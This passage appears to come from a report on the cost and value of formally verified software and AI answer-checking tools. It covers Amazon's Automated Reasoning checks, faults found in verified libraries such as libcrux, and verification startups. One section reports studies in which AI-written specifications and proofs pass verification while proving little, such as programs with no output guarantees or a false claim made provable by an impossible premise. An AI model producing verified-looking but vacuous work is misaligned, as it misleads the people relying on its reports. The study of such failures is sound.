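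A different approach avoids the slow search by limiting how sensitive the network can be. If the correct label leads by a margin $m$, and changing the image by a distance $d$ can reduce that margin by at most $Kd$, then no change smaller than $m/K$ can flip the answer. Calculating this limit takes little more than running the network once. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach to models with billions of parameters. With extra training data, larger versions gained ordinary accuracy but lost certified accuracy, so scaling did not remove the trade-off between the two. The results aren't directly comparable with those above, because this approach limits the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel.

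### Answers that must pass a check

A tool that releases an AI's answers only after a proof check can use the most capable model available, so its penalty is coverage. The best-documented commercial example is Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policies. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

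1. Language models translate the policy document into logical rules, which an expert can review and correct.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into facts and a conclusion.
3. If the three translations do not agree, the service reports that the answer is ambiguous.
4. If they agree, a program called a solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the facts and the rules. The answer is valid only if it must be true.

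In one example, a park charges \$50 for entry, or \$37.50 in the low season. A senior with \$35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot wrongly says no. Entry costs \$35.75 with the usual 40% senior discount, a \$10 processing fee and 10% tax, but visitors can pay part of the price with credits that cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar. Using credits reduces the discount to 25% but still lowers the total to \$35.34. The solver found this case and did not approve the answer, which two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, had judged valid.

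An and colleagues, most of whom work for Amazon, tested the service three times on each of 563 answers about public documents. They had altered some answers to make them wrong or incomplete. They also tested several unverified rivals, including language models that read the document and judged the answer.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
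|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| LINC, a research system that also uses a prover | 75 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Three AI judges that must all agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| One AI judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

Amazon's service approved only 15% of the correct answers. The paper reports "soundness" of 99.4%, but this counts wrong approvals as a share of all requests, including the many that the service didn't approve. A service that approved nothing would score 100% by that measure, so An and colleagues also report how many correct answers the service approved. About one in 18 approved answers was wrong, which would matter more to a customer who acts on them. The single AI judge approved more than three times as many correct answers, with a slightly higher share of mistakes.

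The mistakes arise mainly in translation. The solver can apply the rules it receives correctly, but the language models may have misread the policy or the answer. Raza and Milic-Frayling note in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* that no check of a translation from ordinary language can give a formal guarantee, because ordinary language is often ambiguous.

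The test used rules that nobody had reviewed. In a smaller trial with an airline's refund policy, several person-hours of expert review raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the trial had only 62 questions, 18 of which had answers the service should have rejected. The experts had also seen some of the questions while correcting the rules.

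Coverage also improves if the chatbot can try again. The service returns the reason it rejected an answer, and a language model uses that to revise the answer. Three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% on policies from six businesses, but only from 10.5% to 19.2% on the public documents. The approvals come from the service itself, so these figures don't show how many of the revised answers were right.

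Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. An answer that needs three revisions goes through four checks, which would take 20 to 60 seconds, plus the time spent rewriting. That would be acceptable for a loan application but irritating in a live chat.

Pramaana Labs, a start-up, applies a similar design to fields such as tax. According to Business Standard, its system translates the rules into a formal language and gives an answer only if it can attach a machine-checkable proof. Otherwise, it identifies the rule that prevents the proof. The company's description doesn't include a refusal rate or a typical delay, so the only measured figures for a commercial product are Amazon's own.

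Raza and Milic-Frayling, of a research institute in Qatar, provide figures from outside the industry, although they too tested their own system. Their system has a language model write examples that a rule should allow or forbid, and a solver checks that the translated rule treats them correctly. With GPT-4, the system verified 75.2% of answers on one set of logic puzzles but only 21.7% on questions from American law school entrance exams. After they corrected errors in the answer keys, all the verified answers were right. GPT-4 is an old model, so the system would probably verify more answers with a current one. But company policies rarely state all their rules clearly, as puzzles do.

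### What a withheld answer costs

Whether low coverage matters depends on the cost of a wrong answer. In an invented example, a verified tool proves 70% of its answers and sends the other 30% to a person, who charges \$10 to review each one. Review therefore costs an average of \$3 per query. An unverified rival answers everything and gets 3% wrong. If a wrong answer costs $L$, the rival's errors cost an average of $0.03L$ per query, which is more than the verified tool's review cost when $L$ is over \$100.

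In general, for coverage $c$, a review cost of $r$ and an error rate of $e$, the verified tool is cheaper when

$$L > \frac{(1-c)\,r}{e}$$

This calculation assumes that proven answers are always right, that reviewers make no mistakes, that waiting for them costs nothing and that the two tools have the same price. Better AI improves both tools. If the verified tool's coverage rises to 90%, the threshold falls to \$33, but if the rival's error rate also falls to 1%, the threshold returns to \$100.

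The first assumption matters most. If 1% of the proven answers are wrong, the threshold rises from \$100 to \$130. If more than 4.3% are wrong, the verified tool makes more errors than its rival and is not worth buying, however much an error costs.

A buyer can also have an AI judge check the answers and pay for human review only of those it rejects. Suppose a chatbot gets 3% of its answers wrong, and Amazon's service and the single AI judge approve right and wrong answers at the rates in Amazon's test. A person reviews every answer they don't approve.

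| Checking method | Review cost per query | Wrong answers released per 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | \$0 | 300 |
| AI judge | \$4.64 | 26 |
| Automated Reasoning checks | \$8.55 | 5 |

Amazon's service is cheaper than no checking when an error costs more than about \$290. Its proof check catches more errors than the AI judge, but it sends so many correct answers to reviewers that the service is cheaper than the judge only when an error costs more than about \$1,860.

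If expert review of the rules raised approval of correct answers to 45.5% and eliminated wrong approvals, as it did in the airline trial, the threshold against the AI judge would fall to about \$360. That trial was too small to establish either rate. The calculation also leaves out both services' fees and assumes that a real chatbot's mistakes resemble the artificial ones in the test, though An and colleagues acknowledge that they may not.

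### Which penalties remain

Speed is no longer a good general reason to reject verified code. The encryption and authorization examples run at least as fast as the code they replaced, and further optimisations should become easier to verify as proofs take less work. Verified code is probably still somewhat slower when it competes with unverified hand-tuned assembly or an unverified compiler that optimises aggressively.

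Provable image classifiers are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. AI-written proofs don't solve this, because the accuracy is lost in training. Small controllers with few inputs can often avoid this loss, since current verifiers can handle them without the controllers needing special training.

Low coverage is the main drawback of tools that check an AI's answers. Coverage should improve as language models get better at translating ordinary language into logic, but better models also make unverified answers and AI judges more reliable. For now, these tools suit narrow jobs where the rules are clear and written down, errors have serious consequences, and there is time for a person to handle the cases the tool can't check.

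## Faults found in verified products

Customers who pay extra for a verified tool, or accept its lower coverage, expect fewer failures. Outsiders have tested several verified products to check this. The proofs usually eliminated the faults they covered, but the products still had serious faults in their specifications, their verification tools and the unverified code around the verified part.

### Tests of verified compilers and servers

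In 2011, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr reported on three years of work with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code.

Csmith found errors in CompCert too at first, but they came from parts its developers hadn't verified, such as the stage that reads the C source. After the developers fixed those errors, Csmith ran for about six years of processor time without making CompCert produce wrong code again. This was true of no other compiler that Yang and colleagues tested.

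In 2017, Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and running tests, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. The bugs were most often in the code connecting the verified part to the network and the disk, and otherwise in the specifications and the verification tools. None was in the verified protocols. The researchers then built a tool to test the connecting code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

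The encryption library HACL\* has a longer record in real products, including Firefox and Linux. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the library's developers had to correct the specification twice in nine years. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C code that adapts the library to different processors. That code is only 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified source. Bhargavan helped build HACL\*, but this account agrees with the two outside studies.

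People wrote or guided the proofs in all these systems. The studies suggest that customers in that period could rely on the verified part of a product but had to test everything that interacted with it.

### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

That rule assumes the customer knows which part is verified. A dispute about Cryspen, Bhargavan's company (called CE Labs in some later documents), began in February 2026 and was largely about this. Cryspen makes libcrux, an encryption library written in Rust. In *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (2024), Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues described how they proved the library's ML-KEM code correct.

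In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that the libcrux library could produce different keys from the same starting data on different computers. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), by Symbolic Software, a firm that audits encryption software, traces the fault to unverified code that replaces an instruction some processors lack. The firm reported four more faults in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, and later a fifth. By June 2026 its founder, Nadim Kobeissi, had listed thirteen. His paper *Verification Theatre* (2026) places nine of these in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

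| Fault | Where it was | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inputs to the substitute for a processor instruction | unverified code | wrong keys and signatures on some ARM machines |
| Message counter that returns to zero after 4.3 billion messages | unverified code | attackers may be able to read messages |
| No check for an all-zero shared secret | unverified code | an attacker can make the session keys predictable |
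| Wrapper that mishandles an error from verified code | unverified code | one malformed message crashes the program |
| Wrong rounding constant in ML-KEM | specification | none on the running program |
| Missing step in ML-KEM encryption | specification | none on the running program |
| Claim that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | proof | none known on the running program |
| Wrong rule for multiplication on some Intel processors | assumption used by proofs | proofs that rely on it establish nothing |

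Some of the faults had practical effects. Kobeissi reports that one in unverified code caused real decryption failures in the part of the messaging app Signal that renews its encryption keys. One of the minor faults reduced the number of possible keys from $2^{256}$ to $2^{251}$, which Symbolic Software itself considers enough to prevent guessing.

Bhargavan replied on 12 February. He accepted responsibility for the processor fault, which he had introduced in code that his own test machines never ran. He said that libcrux was a pre-release product, that its documentation listed which modules were verified, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He also said he had learned to be more precise about guarantees and that Cryspen was rewriting its documentation.

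Symbolic Software then looked for faults in the verified part and reported three. The rounding error is the easiest to follow. ML-KEM shortens numbers below 3,329 to $d$ binary digits, and the receiver expands each shortened number $y$ again. Whole-number division rounds down, so to round to the nearest number the program first adds half the divisor:

$$\text{Decompress}_d(y) = \left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

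The specification added 1,664 instead of $2^{d-1}$. That is the right constant for the opposite step, in which the divisor is 3,329, and somebody had apparently copied it. For $d = 4$ and $y = 1$ the correct answer is 208, and the specification gave 312. (Symbolic Software says the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of $d$ it lists. That is true of four of them, but for $d = 11$ they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs.)

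The Rust code used the correct formula, so customers' programs were unaffected. A complete attempt to prove that the code matched the incorrect specification would have failed and exposed the error, but the developers had told F\*, the proof language, to accept without proof that the two matched. The false claim about 12-bit numbers went undetected for a similar reason. The default settings skipped the slowest proofs, and Symbolic Software found nothing in the project that ever switched them on. Cryspen's status page still listed that module as verified for correctness.

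Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. Symbolic Software's account of the settings contradicts this for the slow modules. His statement that nobody had found a bug in the verified code may have been true of the programs customers ran, but it meant less than it appeared to, because some of the code that Cryspen listed as verified had no completed proof. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, reports that 58.4% of deployed ML-KEM code had checked proofs and that the version for ARM phones had none.

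Most of the technical findings seem sound. Symbolic Software (2026) reported two further faults in how libcrux checks digital signatures, and Cryspen fixed both in March. In August, VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) listed several libcrux faults as genuine and repaired, including the crash and the reduced number of keys.

Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, is not neutral, though, because it sells audits and in May released a competitor to hpke-rs, announced in its *hpke-ng* (2026). Valsorda, whose bug report started the dispute, was among those who thought Kobeissi's approach lacked good faith, according to Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports*. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and adopted them four days later.

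Cryspen's handling of the November fault matters more to a buyer than these disputes. Cryspen repaired the fault without announcing it. A volunteer filed the only public warning, and Cryspen asked that it name an internal component instead of the packages that customers install. Bhargavan later conceded that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to a Register article quoted by flyingpenguin.

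Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified encryption code and found the same types of failure. The two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically. This suggests that customers should judge a supplier's verification practices as well as its use of formal methods.

### What an AI-written proof may leave out

Experts wrote most of Cryspen's specifications and could at least have noticed a wrong constant. An AI that writes the program, the specification and the proof adds another risk, because its proof can be valid but establish very little about the program. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

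In Dafny, programmers use an "ensures" clause to state what a function's result must satisfy. A function without one can still pass verification. Dafny checks, for example, that the function finishes and never reads outside a list, but not that its answer is right. Without the clause, a function meant to find the largest number in a list would pass even if it always returned 0.

Vempaty and colleagues first reproduced a method published by Li and colleagues, in which an AI writes a program in Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 generate ten programs for each problem in three sets of short programming exercises. They then checked whether each program that Dafny accepted had an ensures clause, and whether any such clause referred to a predicate or function defined in the specification.

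| Exercises | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any ensures clause | Accepted programs with a clause that refers to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,625 of 1,640 (99.1%) | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,217 of 2,280 (97.2%) | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 9,731 of 10,550 (92.2%) | 10.6% | 2.3% |

A seller could truthfully advertise that 99.1% of these programs passed formal verification, even though about 95% of the accepted programs had no formal specification of what they should output. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed an extended set of HumanEval tests, so at least 355 of the programs that Dafny accepted failed those tests.

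Vempaty and colleagues do not blame Li's method, which was never meant to prove full correctness. Claude copied a pattern from the method's sample prompt, which contains a function with no `ensures` clause and some examples of expected answers. Dafny assumes those examples are correct during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

The last column of the table also does not measure empty proofs. A clause such as "the result is twice the input" can be a complete specification without referring to anything defined elsewhere, and a clause that refers to the specification can be trivial if the definition it names is always true. The middle column avoids the first problem, and its figures are still low.

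The second experiment used a stricter system that Vempaty and colleagues built. It rejects any component whose `ensures` clauses don't refer to the specification, and it verifies every component before translating the program into Rust. The team then ran the fully verified programs on tests that the AI had not seen.

| Exercises | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
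| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

The most likely explanation is that many of the specifications didn't capture what the exercise asked for. Vempaty and colleagues don't claim that this explains every failure, since the translation into Rust, the testing software or the benchmark's answers could also be wrong. The stricter system fully verified only about half of the attempts on the easier exercises and 22% on the harder ones.

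A program that works can still have a poor specification. On the VeriContest problems, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 passed all the benchmark's checks, which also test the specification against right and wrong answers. A weak specification does no harm while the program is correct, but if an AI later changes the program, an incorrect version may still pass verification.

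These results come from one family of models and short exercises, and the rates would probably differ for a commercial product whose specification an expert had reviewed. Other tests also show AI misstating what it has to prove. Tolmach and Klaus describe one in which an AI had to formalise a deliberately false claim, that if $3^x = 5$ then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). The AI specified that $x$ was a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the condition can never hold and the false claim becomes provable.

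In another test, researchers asked Claude to specify how the data store etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned, in effect, the specification from the appendix of the paper that introduced the underlying protocol. This specification passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's actual code. In that test, specifications by leading models scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real software. Having a second AI review specifications helps only partly. In a study of Rust programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

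### What testing adds

Inc. Russia reports that Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, says a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. He also says his company's tests found further defects in code after formal verification. Antithesis runs a customer's software in a simulation, introduces common failures and replays any crash exactly. The article doesn't identify the code or the defects, so this is more a competitor's claim than a finding.

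Wilson doesn't claim that testing is enough either. In Signals and Threads' *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026), he says that no single technique can find all bugs, because computer scientists have proved the general problem unsolvable. He recommends combining as many techniques as possible, since adding one rarely makes matters worse. The interviewer works for Jane Street, a trading firm that is a customer of Antithesis and an investor in it.

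The Cryspen faults show how proof and testing complement each other. An ordinary test would have to send more than 4 billion messages before the message counter returned to zero. A routine proof that no number overflows would have exposed the flaw without sending any. Symbolic Software is therefore too hasty in describing its first findings as bugs that formal verification isn't designed to catch. The processor fault, by contrast, was outside the verified code, and anyone who ran the same test on two kinds of machine could have seen it.

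Bhargavan agrees that testing and review are as essential for verified libraries as for unverified ones, but argues that a proof removes whole classes of bugs from most of the code and leaves testers much less to search. Tolmach and Klaus suggest checking for remaining differences between a program and its mathematical model by running both on the same random inputs and comparing the answers. This can't prove that the two match, but it takes little effort and catches some translation errors.

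Proof companies and testing companies use the word "verification" differently. Antithesis (2026) calls itself "the autonomous software verification company" in a press release, although its product is a form of testing, so a buyer who sees the word on a product can't assume that a proof exists.

### What a "verified" label is worth

The word "verified" alone should therefore add little to the buyer's confidence in the certificate, $b$. It could describe CompCert's thoroughly tested core, a library in which some proofs never ran, or a program with no formal guarantee about its answer. Protection against rare failures is a credence good, meaning that customers can't judge its quality even after using it.

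Learning more about a proof can greatly change its value to a buyer. In the invented example with a \$500,000 loss, the proof was worth \$750 a year at 50% confidence. If details about the proof raised the buyer's confidence to 90%, it would be worth \$1,350. If the buyer learned that the proof didn't cover their processor, it would be worth nothing, and they would be right to choose the cheaper tool.

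The faults described above suggest what a useful certificate would contain.

| What the certificate should disclose | A fault that shows why |
|---|---|
| The full specification in readable form, and who reviewed it | libcrux's ML-KEM specification had two errors from its first version |
| The functions, versions and processors that the proof covers | the code that gave wrong keys on some ARM machines was unverified |
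| Everything assumed or skipped, with instructions for rerunning the complete proof | libcrux's default settings skipped slow proofs |
| The translators, compilers and hardware models the proof relies on | a false rule about Intel processors invalidated the proofs that used it |
| Tests of the unverified parts and of the specification | over a tenth of fully verified Rust programs failed hidden tests |
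| Known faults, under the name of the product that customers install | Cryspen asked for the warning about the processor fault to name an internal component |

A supplier can generate much of this automatically, but an expert still has to review the specification. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia.

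Google DeepMind's verification of Signal's encryption code comes closer to this standard. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification. AI agents then wrote more than six million lines of proof in four weeks and marked about 1% of the material for people to recheck. The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and both times the system proved that the altered version was insecure.

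Planting faults is a good test of a specification, because one that is too weak will let some of them through. But two is a small number, since a specification that excluded only half of all such faults would still have a 25% chance of excluding both. With twenty planted faults chosen by an outsider, its chance of excluding them all would be less than one in a million.

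## Who buys verified software, and why others do not

Verified software was available long before AI could write proofs. Most buyers who adopted it voluntarily built a small verified component, such as an encryption library, into a much larger unverified product.

### Where verified code has spread

Firefox users rely on HACL\*, a verified encryption library, though few of them know it. Firefox's engineers chose the library. Researchers had already written the proofs, the library was free, and its code ran about as fast as the best unverified C. Every term on the right side of the break-even condition was therefore close to zero, so even a small benefit was enough to justify adoption. This shows that engineers will accept a proof when it is free, which is weaker evidence of demand than the number of users suggests.

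Encryption also suits proof because its specifications hardly change. The hash function SHA-256 has had the same definition since the early 2000s. Inc. Russia reports that Apple has verified an encryption library of its own, but that its engineers have to be cautious about updates because the audits take so long.

Amazon is a different kind of customer because it both writes and runs the verified code. It knows how good its own proofs are, so it does not face the lemons problem. It also loses business if its authorization engine fails. And it can spread the cost of a proof over a huge number of requests. At a billion requests a second, a proof that cost \$10 million (an invented figure) would add less than a ten-millionth of a cent to each request in its first year.

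Even Amazon doesn't prove all of its software correct. Falda (2026) notes in *Federated Formal Verification* that Amazon's engineers used model checking, which takes less work than proof, on the designs of several storage and database services. A model checker explores every state that a small version of a design can reach. It can find serious design errors, but a check with three servers doesn't cover a system with five, and it doesn't show that the finished code follows the design.

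Most companies that pay for a finished verified product build machines that can kill people. The German company AbsInt sells licences for the verified compiler CompCert, whose known users include makers of aircraft software. The best-known early users of the seL4 kernel were in defence research programmes. Aviation and defence buyers face certification rules or spend public money, so these sales are weaker evidence of free choice than the encryption and Amazon cases.

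Nobody has proved the whole kernel of Linux, Windows or macOS correct, although Linux contains some verified code from HACL\*. Linux has roughly 40 million lines of code. At the \$127 per line that the seL4 team estimated for repeating its own project, a proof would cost about \$5 billion, assuming the cost grows no faster than the code. Each new release also includes thousands of changes, any of which could break part of the proof.

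### Chips after the Pentium bug

In 1994 a mathematics professor noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly. Intel had left a few entries out of a lookup table. The company set aside \$475 million for the recall. Intel estimated that one random division in nine billion would come out wrong, so a billion random tests would have had only about a 10% chance of finding the fault.

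Intel and AMD then began proving that their arithmetic circuits were correct. Late repairs are expensive, as Omohundro pointed out. Chip makers also bear much of the loss from errors themselves, and arithmetic has a clear specification. This makes chips the most likely place for proof to become routine without a legal requirement.

Formal verification has become common in chip design, but most chip design still relies on simulation, in which engineers run a model of the chip on chosen inputs. Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, said in *Bridging the Frontier* (Smith, 2023) that the market for formal tools was about 40% of the size of the simulation market. He still called formal verification "not yet mainstream", nearly thirty years after the Pentium bug. Darbari sells training and consulting in formal verification, so he gains if chip makers think they should use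 more of it.

His company's announcements describe some of what customers get. Axiomise (2025) describes work on a processor core for Bluespec, which had relied on simulation and testing its designs in reprogrammable chips. Within a few weeks, the proof work had exposed early bugs and several livelocks, faults in which parts of a circuit keep reacting to one another without making progress. For another customer, Akeana, Axiomise (2026) reports that the proof work also identified circuitry the chip might not need. Removing it would make the chip smaller, a benefit buyers can see without waiting years for a failure.

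Press releases feature satisfied customers, and neither of these gives a price. According to the 2025 release, Axiomise's main tool had checked "over a dozen processors" in six years, or about two a year. Bluespec kept its usual tests and added proofs to them.

In the successful cases, the verified part is small and changes slowly, many products or users share it, and its purpose is clear enough to write down. In the strongest cases, Amazon and the chip makers, the company that paid for the proof would also have borne the cost of a failure.

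### The missing proofs for Raft

Some software seems to meet most of those conditions and still has no proof. Kubernetes, which runs much of the world's cloud software, keeps its records in a database called etcd. etcd uses Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of the same data consistent on several servers.

The servers elect a leader, which adds each change to a shared log and treats it as final once a majority of the servers have stored it. Any two majorities share at least one server, so the majority that elects the next leader includes a server that has every final change. Servers do not vote for a candidate whose log is behind their own.

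Adding servers can break this reasoning. Suppose a group of three, A, B and C, grows to five by adding D and E. If A and B haven't yet received the change, they still count two servers as a majority. C, D and E are a majority of the new group. The two majorities have no server in common, so they could elect two leaders and accept conflicting changes. Raft can prevent this with a transition period, during which every decision needs a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one.

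Falda lists the widely used Raft libraries, including those in etcd, TiKV, CockroachDB, YugabyteDB and ScyllaDB, and found no published machine-checked proof for any of their implementations. He also found none for the systems Google uses for the same purpose. A company could have an unpublished proof, but it would have little reason to hide one from customers.

Researchers have verified versions of Raft and similar protocols, usually with important features missing. The 2015 proof of Verdi's version of Raft left out changes to the group of servers, the step that can produce two leaders, and the deletion of old log entries, without which the log would grow forever. That proof took roughly two person-years, and IronFleet's proof of a related protocol took 3.7. MongoDB changes its group of servers using a protocol that researchers have proved safe, but the proof doesn't cover MongoDB's code.

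The makers of these libraries do spend money on reliability. Most of them rely on fault injection, in which they deliberately cut network connections and stop servers to see whether any data disappears. etcd's developers were also willing to put work into some formal assurance, though not into a full proof. In 2024 they added a partial formal specification and a tool that checks recordings of the running program against it.

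Falda's explanation is that teams routinely abandon verification when they see how long it will take, but he offers no testimony from the teams behind these libraries. There are other possible reasons. Raft code depends on clocks, disks and networks, which are harder to specify than an encryption function. The products also differ, so one proof can't serve them all. TiKV, for instance, departs from the published protocol in how it changes its group of servers. Maintainers also often give their library away, so when it loses data, other people bear most of the loss.

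Falda, who works for the cryptocurrency exchange Bullish, reports that AI agents have removed the cost barrier for his own team. The existing proof of the team's Raft code for Mercury, a trading platform, assumed 26 statements without proving them. Agents working in parallel proved all 26 in 17 hours, which he would have expected to take five to seven person-months without them. The work also uncovered four bugs in the platform, one of which could have multiplied a charge by a trillion, turning one cent into \$10 billion.

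The result has a large trusted base. The agents proved many of the statements in a different proof language from the main specification, and a person had to judge whether the two versions meant the same thing. Falda calls this the main open problem. He is also promoting his own method. But Bullish is the kind of customer likely to meet the break-even condition, since an exchange is accountable for charges it miscalculates.

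Other exchanges have the same incentive, but Falda found no published proof that the arithmetic is correct in any production matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. He says most exchanges rely on tests.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. Usually anyone can read the code, an attacker who finds a flaw can take the money within minutes, and the theft may be irreversible. Many contracts are also short and difficult to change after release. Buyers should therefore have more reason to value proof in smart contracts than in most other software.

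Developers can protect their software with audits, bounties and proofs, alone or together. For an audit, they pay an expert an agreed fee, whether or not the expert finds anything. A bounty costs nothing until an outsider reports a flaw, but a reward of \$1 million may not tempt somebody who could steal \$50 million. A proof covers every possible transaction, but only for the properties in the specification.

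Certora sells proofs and audits for smart contracts and, unusually, publishes prices for its automated tool. Its *Engagement & Pricing* lists a basic plan at \$120 a month plus usage and an enterprise plan from \$3,000 a month. Audits and proofs by its own researchers have no list price. The company sells both, which suggests that its customers don't regard one as a replacement for the other.

The enterprise plan costs at least \$36,000 a year. Suppose a contract holds \$50 million, its developers would bear 30% of a total loss, and they have 50% confidence in the proof. Then the plan pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of losing everything by about half a percentage point. This excludes the developers' own time, but the reduction needed would be much larger at seL4's costs.

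It is hard to say whether developers choose proofs at these prices, because reliable counts of how many smart contracts have a proof, an audit or a bounty are scarce. With those counts, smart contracts could be the best natural experiment on demand for proof. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, considers formal verification an important defence against attacks but doesn't expect it to solve every problem, according to Inc. Russia.

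### What practitioners report

In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) give the most detailed account of why verification projects succeed or stall. They approached 56 people with experience of proving programs correct and interviewed 30, from 17 institutions, for about an hour each, asking everyone about one success and one failure. They dropped one interview because the person lacked relevant experience, which left 29. One researcher labelled the topics in the transcripts without a fixed list of categories and grouped them into themes, and a second researcher reviewed the result.

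Brugger and colleagues concluded that teams do best when they concentrate on the most critical components, start verifying early, have mature tools, and can fit verification into how their engineers already develop software. Of the 29 interviewees, 22 named the software's importance as a main reason to verify it, and eight mentioned how many people use it. Eleven said that verification needs well-defined requirements. These findings closely match what the successful products have in common.

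Engineers who start verification early can write code that is easier to prove, but new code changes often, and each change can break a proof. Several interviewees preferred to verify code that had stopped changing.

The study also identified five obstacles. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the experiments with AI-written proofs, not on the interviews.

| Obstacle | What interviewees reported | What AI changes |
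|---|---|---|
| The cost often exceeds the benefit | 10 of 29 raised this as a barrier to adoption | much lower cost, but no direct change in the benefit |
| Specifications and annotations take a lot of work | 7 found requirements hard to express formally | AI can write most annotations, but people still have to settle the requirements |
| Verification takes expertise and a different way of thinking | 19 said it requires a lot of expertise | fewer experts for proofs, though some still have to review specifications |
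| Automatic tools help but are slow and hard to understand | 16 had trouble with speed, and 9 described the tools as black boxes | agents can keep trying without supervision, but slow checks stay slow |
| Proofs need repair when the code changes | 12 discussed this | agents can make many of the repairs |

Some problems lay in persuading people rather than in the proofs. One interviewee said that engineering teams had refused automatically generated code because it looked horrible. Fifteen found it hard to explain their work to people outside the field, and six described trouble convincing them of its value. A supplier whose staff can't explain a proof to their own colleagues will struggle even more with customers, so buyers may still have little confidence in a certificate even when the proof is good.

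In a larger survey in 2020, Garavel and colleagues asked 130 experts in formal methods 30 questions. According to Brugger and colleagues, the survey also found that the main obstacles included a lack of expertise, hard-to-use tools and poor performance, but it didn't explicitly discuss the work of keeping proofs up to date.

Interviews like these are good evidence about what happens inside a project, because an engineer knows whether a proof broke last month, even if they overestimate how often that happens. The interviews are much poorer evidence about demand, since nobody took part because they had considered a verified product and bought something else. Fourteen of the 30 interviewees were students, mostly working on doctorates, and only nine worked in industry, although 27 of the interviews covered industrial projects. Seventeen had helped develop tools they used.

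The interviewers also let people raise their own topics, so the 19 who didn't mention cost as a barrier may still have thought verification too expensive. Most of the experience the interviewees described came from before AI could write the proofs. Eight were looking forward to AI help with specifications or proofs, and one thought it could change the balance of costs and benefits.

### AI companies in 2026

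Investors have since put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies that expect such a change. Most sell verification to software developers, while a few, such as Pramaana Labs, would sell verified answers directly.

| Company | Reported funding | Named users | Published price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | \$295 million | Tensordyne and DIII-D, with Nvidia reportedly testing | pay per use, rate not listed |
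| Axiom | \$200 million in its March 2026 round | none found | none found |
| &Truth | \$70 million | none found | none found |
| Pramaana Labs | \$27 million | none found | none found |
| Midas | \$10 million | none found | none found |
| Sequent | \$2.2 million | none found | none found |

These sums total about \$604 million. They measure investors' expectations rather than sales to customers. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* reports that Axiom was valued at \$1.6 billion in March 2026, when it had about 20 employees. That is about \$80 million per employee, a valuation that only makes sense if investors are counting on future sales.

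Harmonic expanded from mathematics into verifying software and chip designs in October 2026, according to KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. By then, a \$120 million funding round had valued the company at \$1.45 billion. Its AI system, Aristotle, works on programs in C and chip designs in Verilog. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle*, an ordinary program without any AI translates the customer's code into Lean. The customer either states the property to be proved in the code or describes it in plain English for the AI to turn into a formal statement. The AI then searches for a proof, and Lean checks each step.

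For each property, Aristotle either proves it and lists the assumptions behind the proof, refutes it with an example that makes the customer's own code fail, or marks it as unresolved. This avoids some of the problems in Cryspen's libraries, where skipped proofs looked like finished ones, but the customer still has to check that a property the AI wrote means what they intended.

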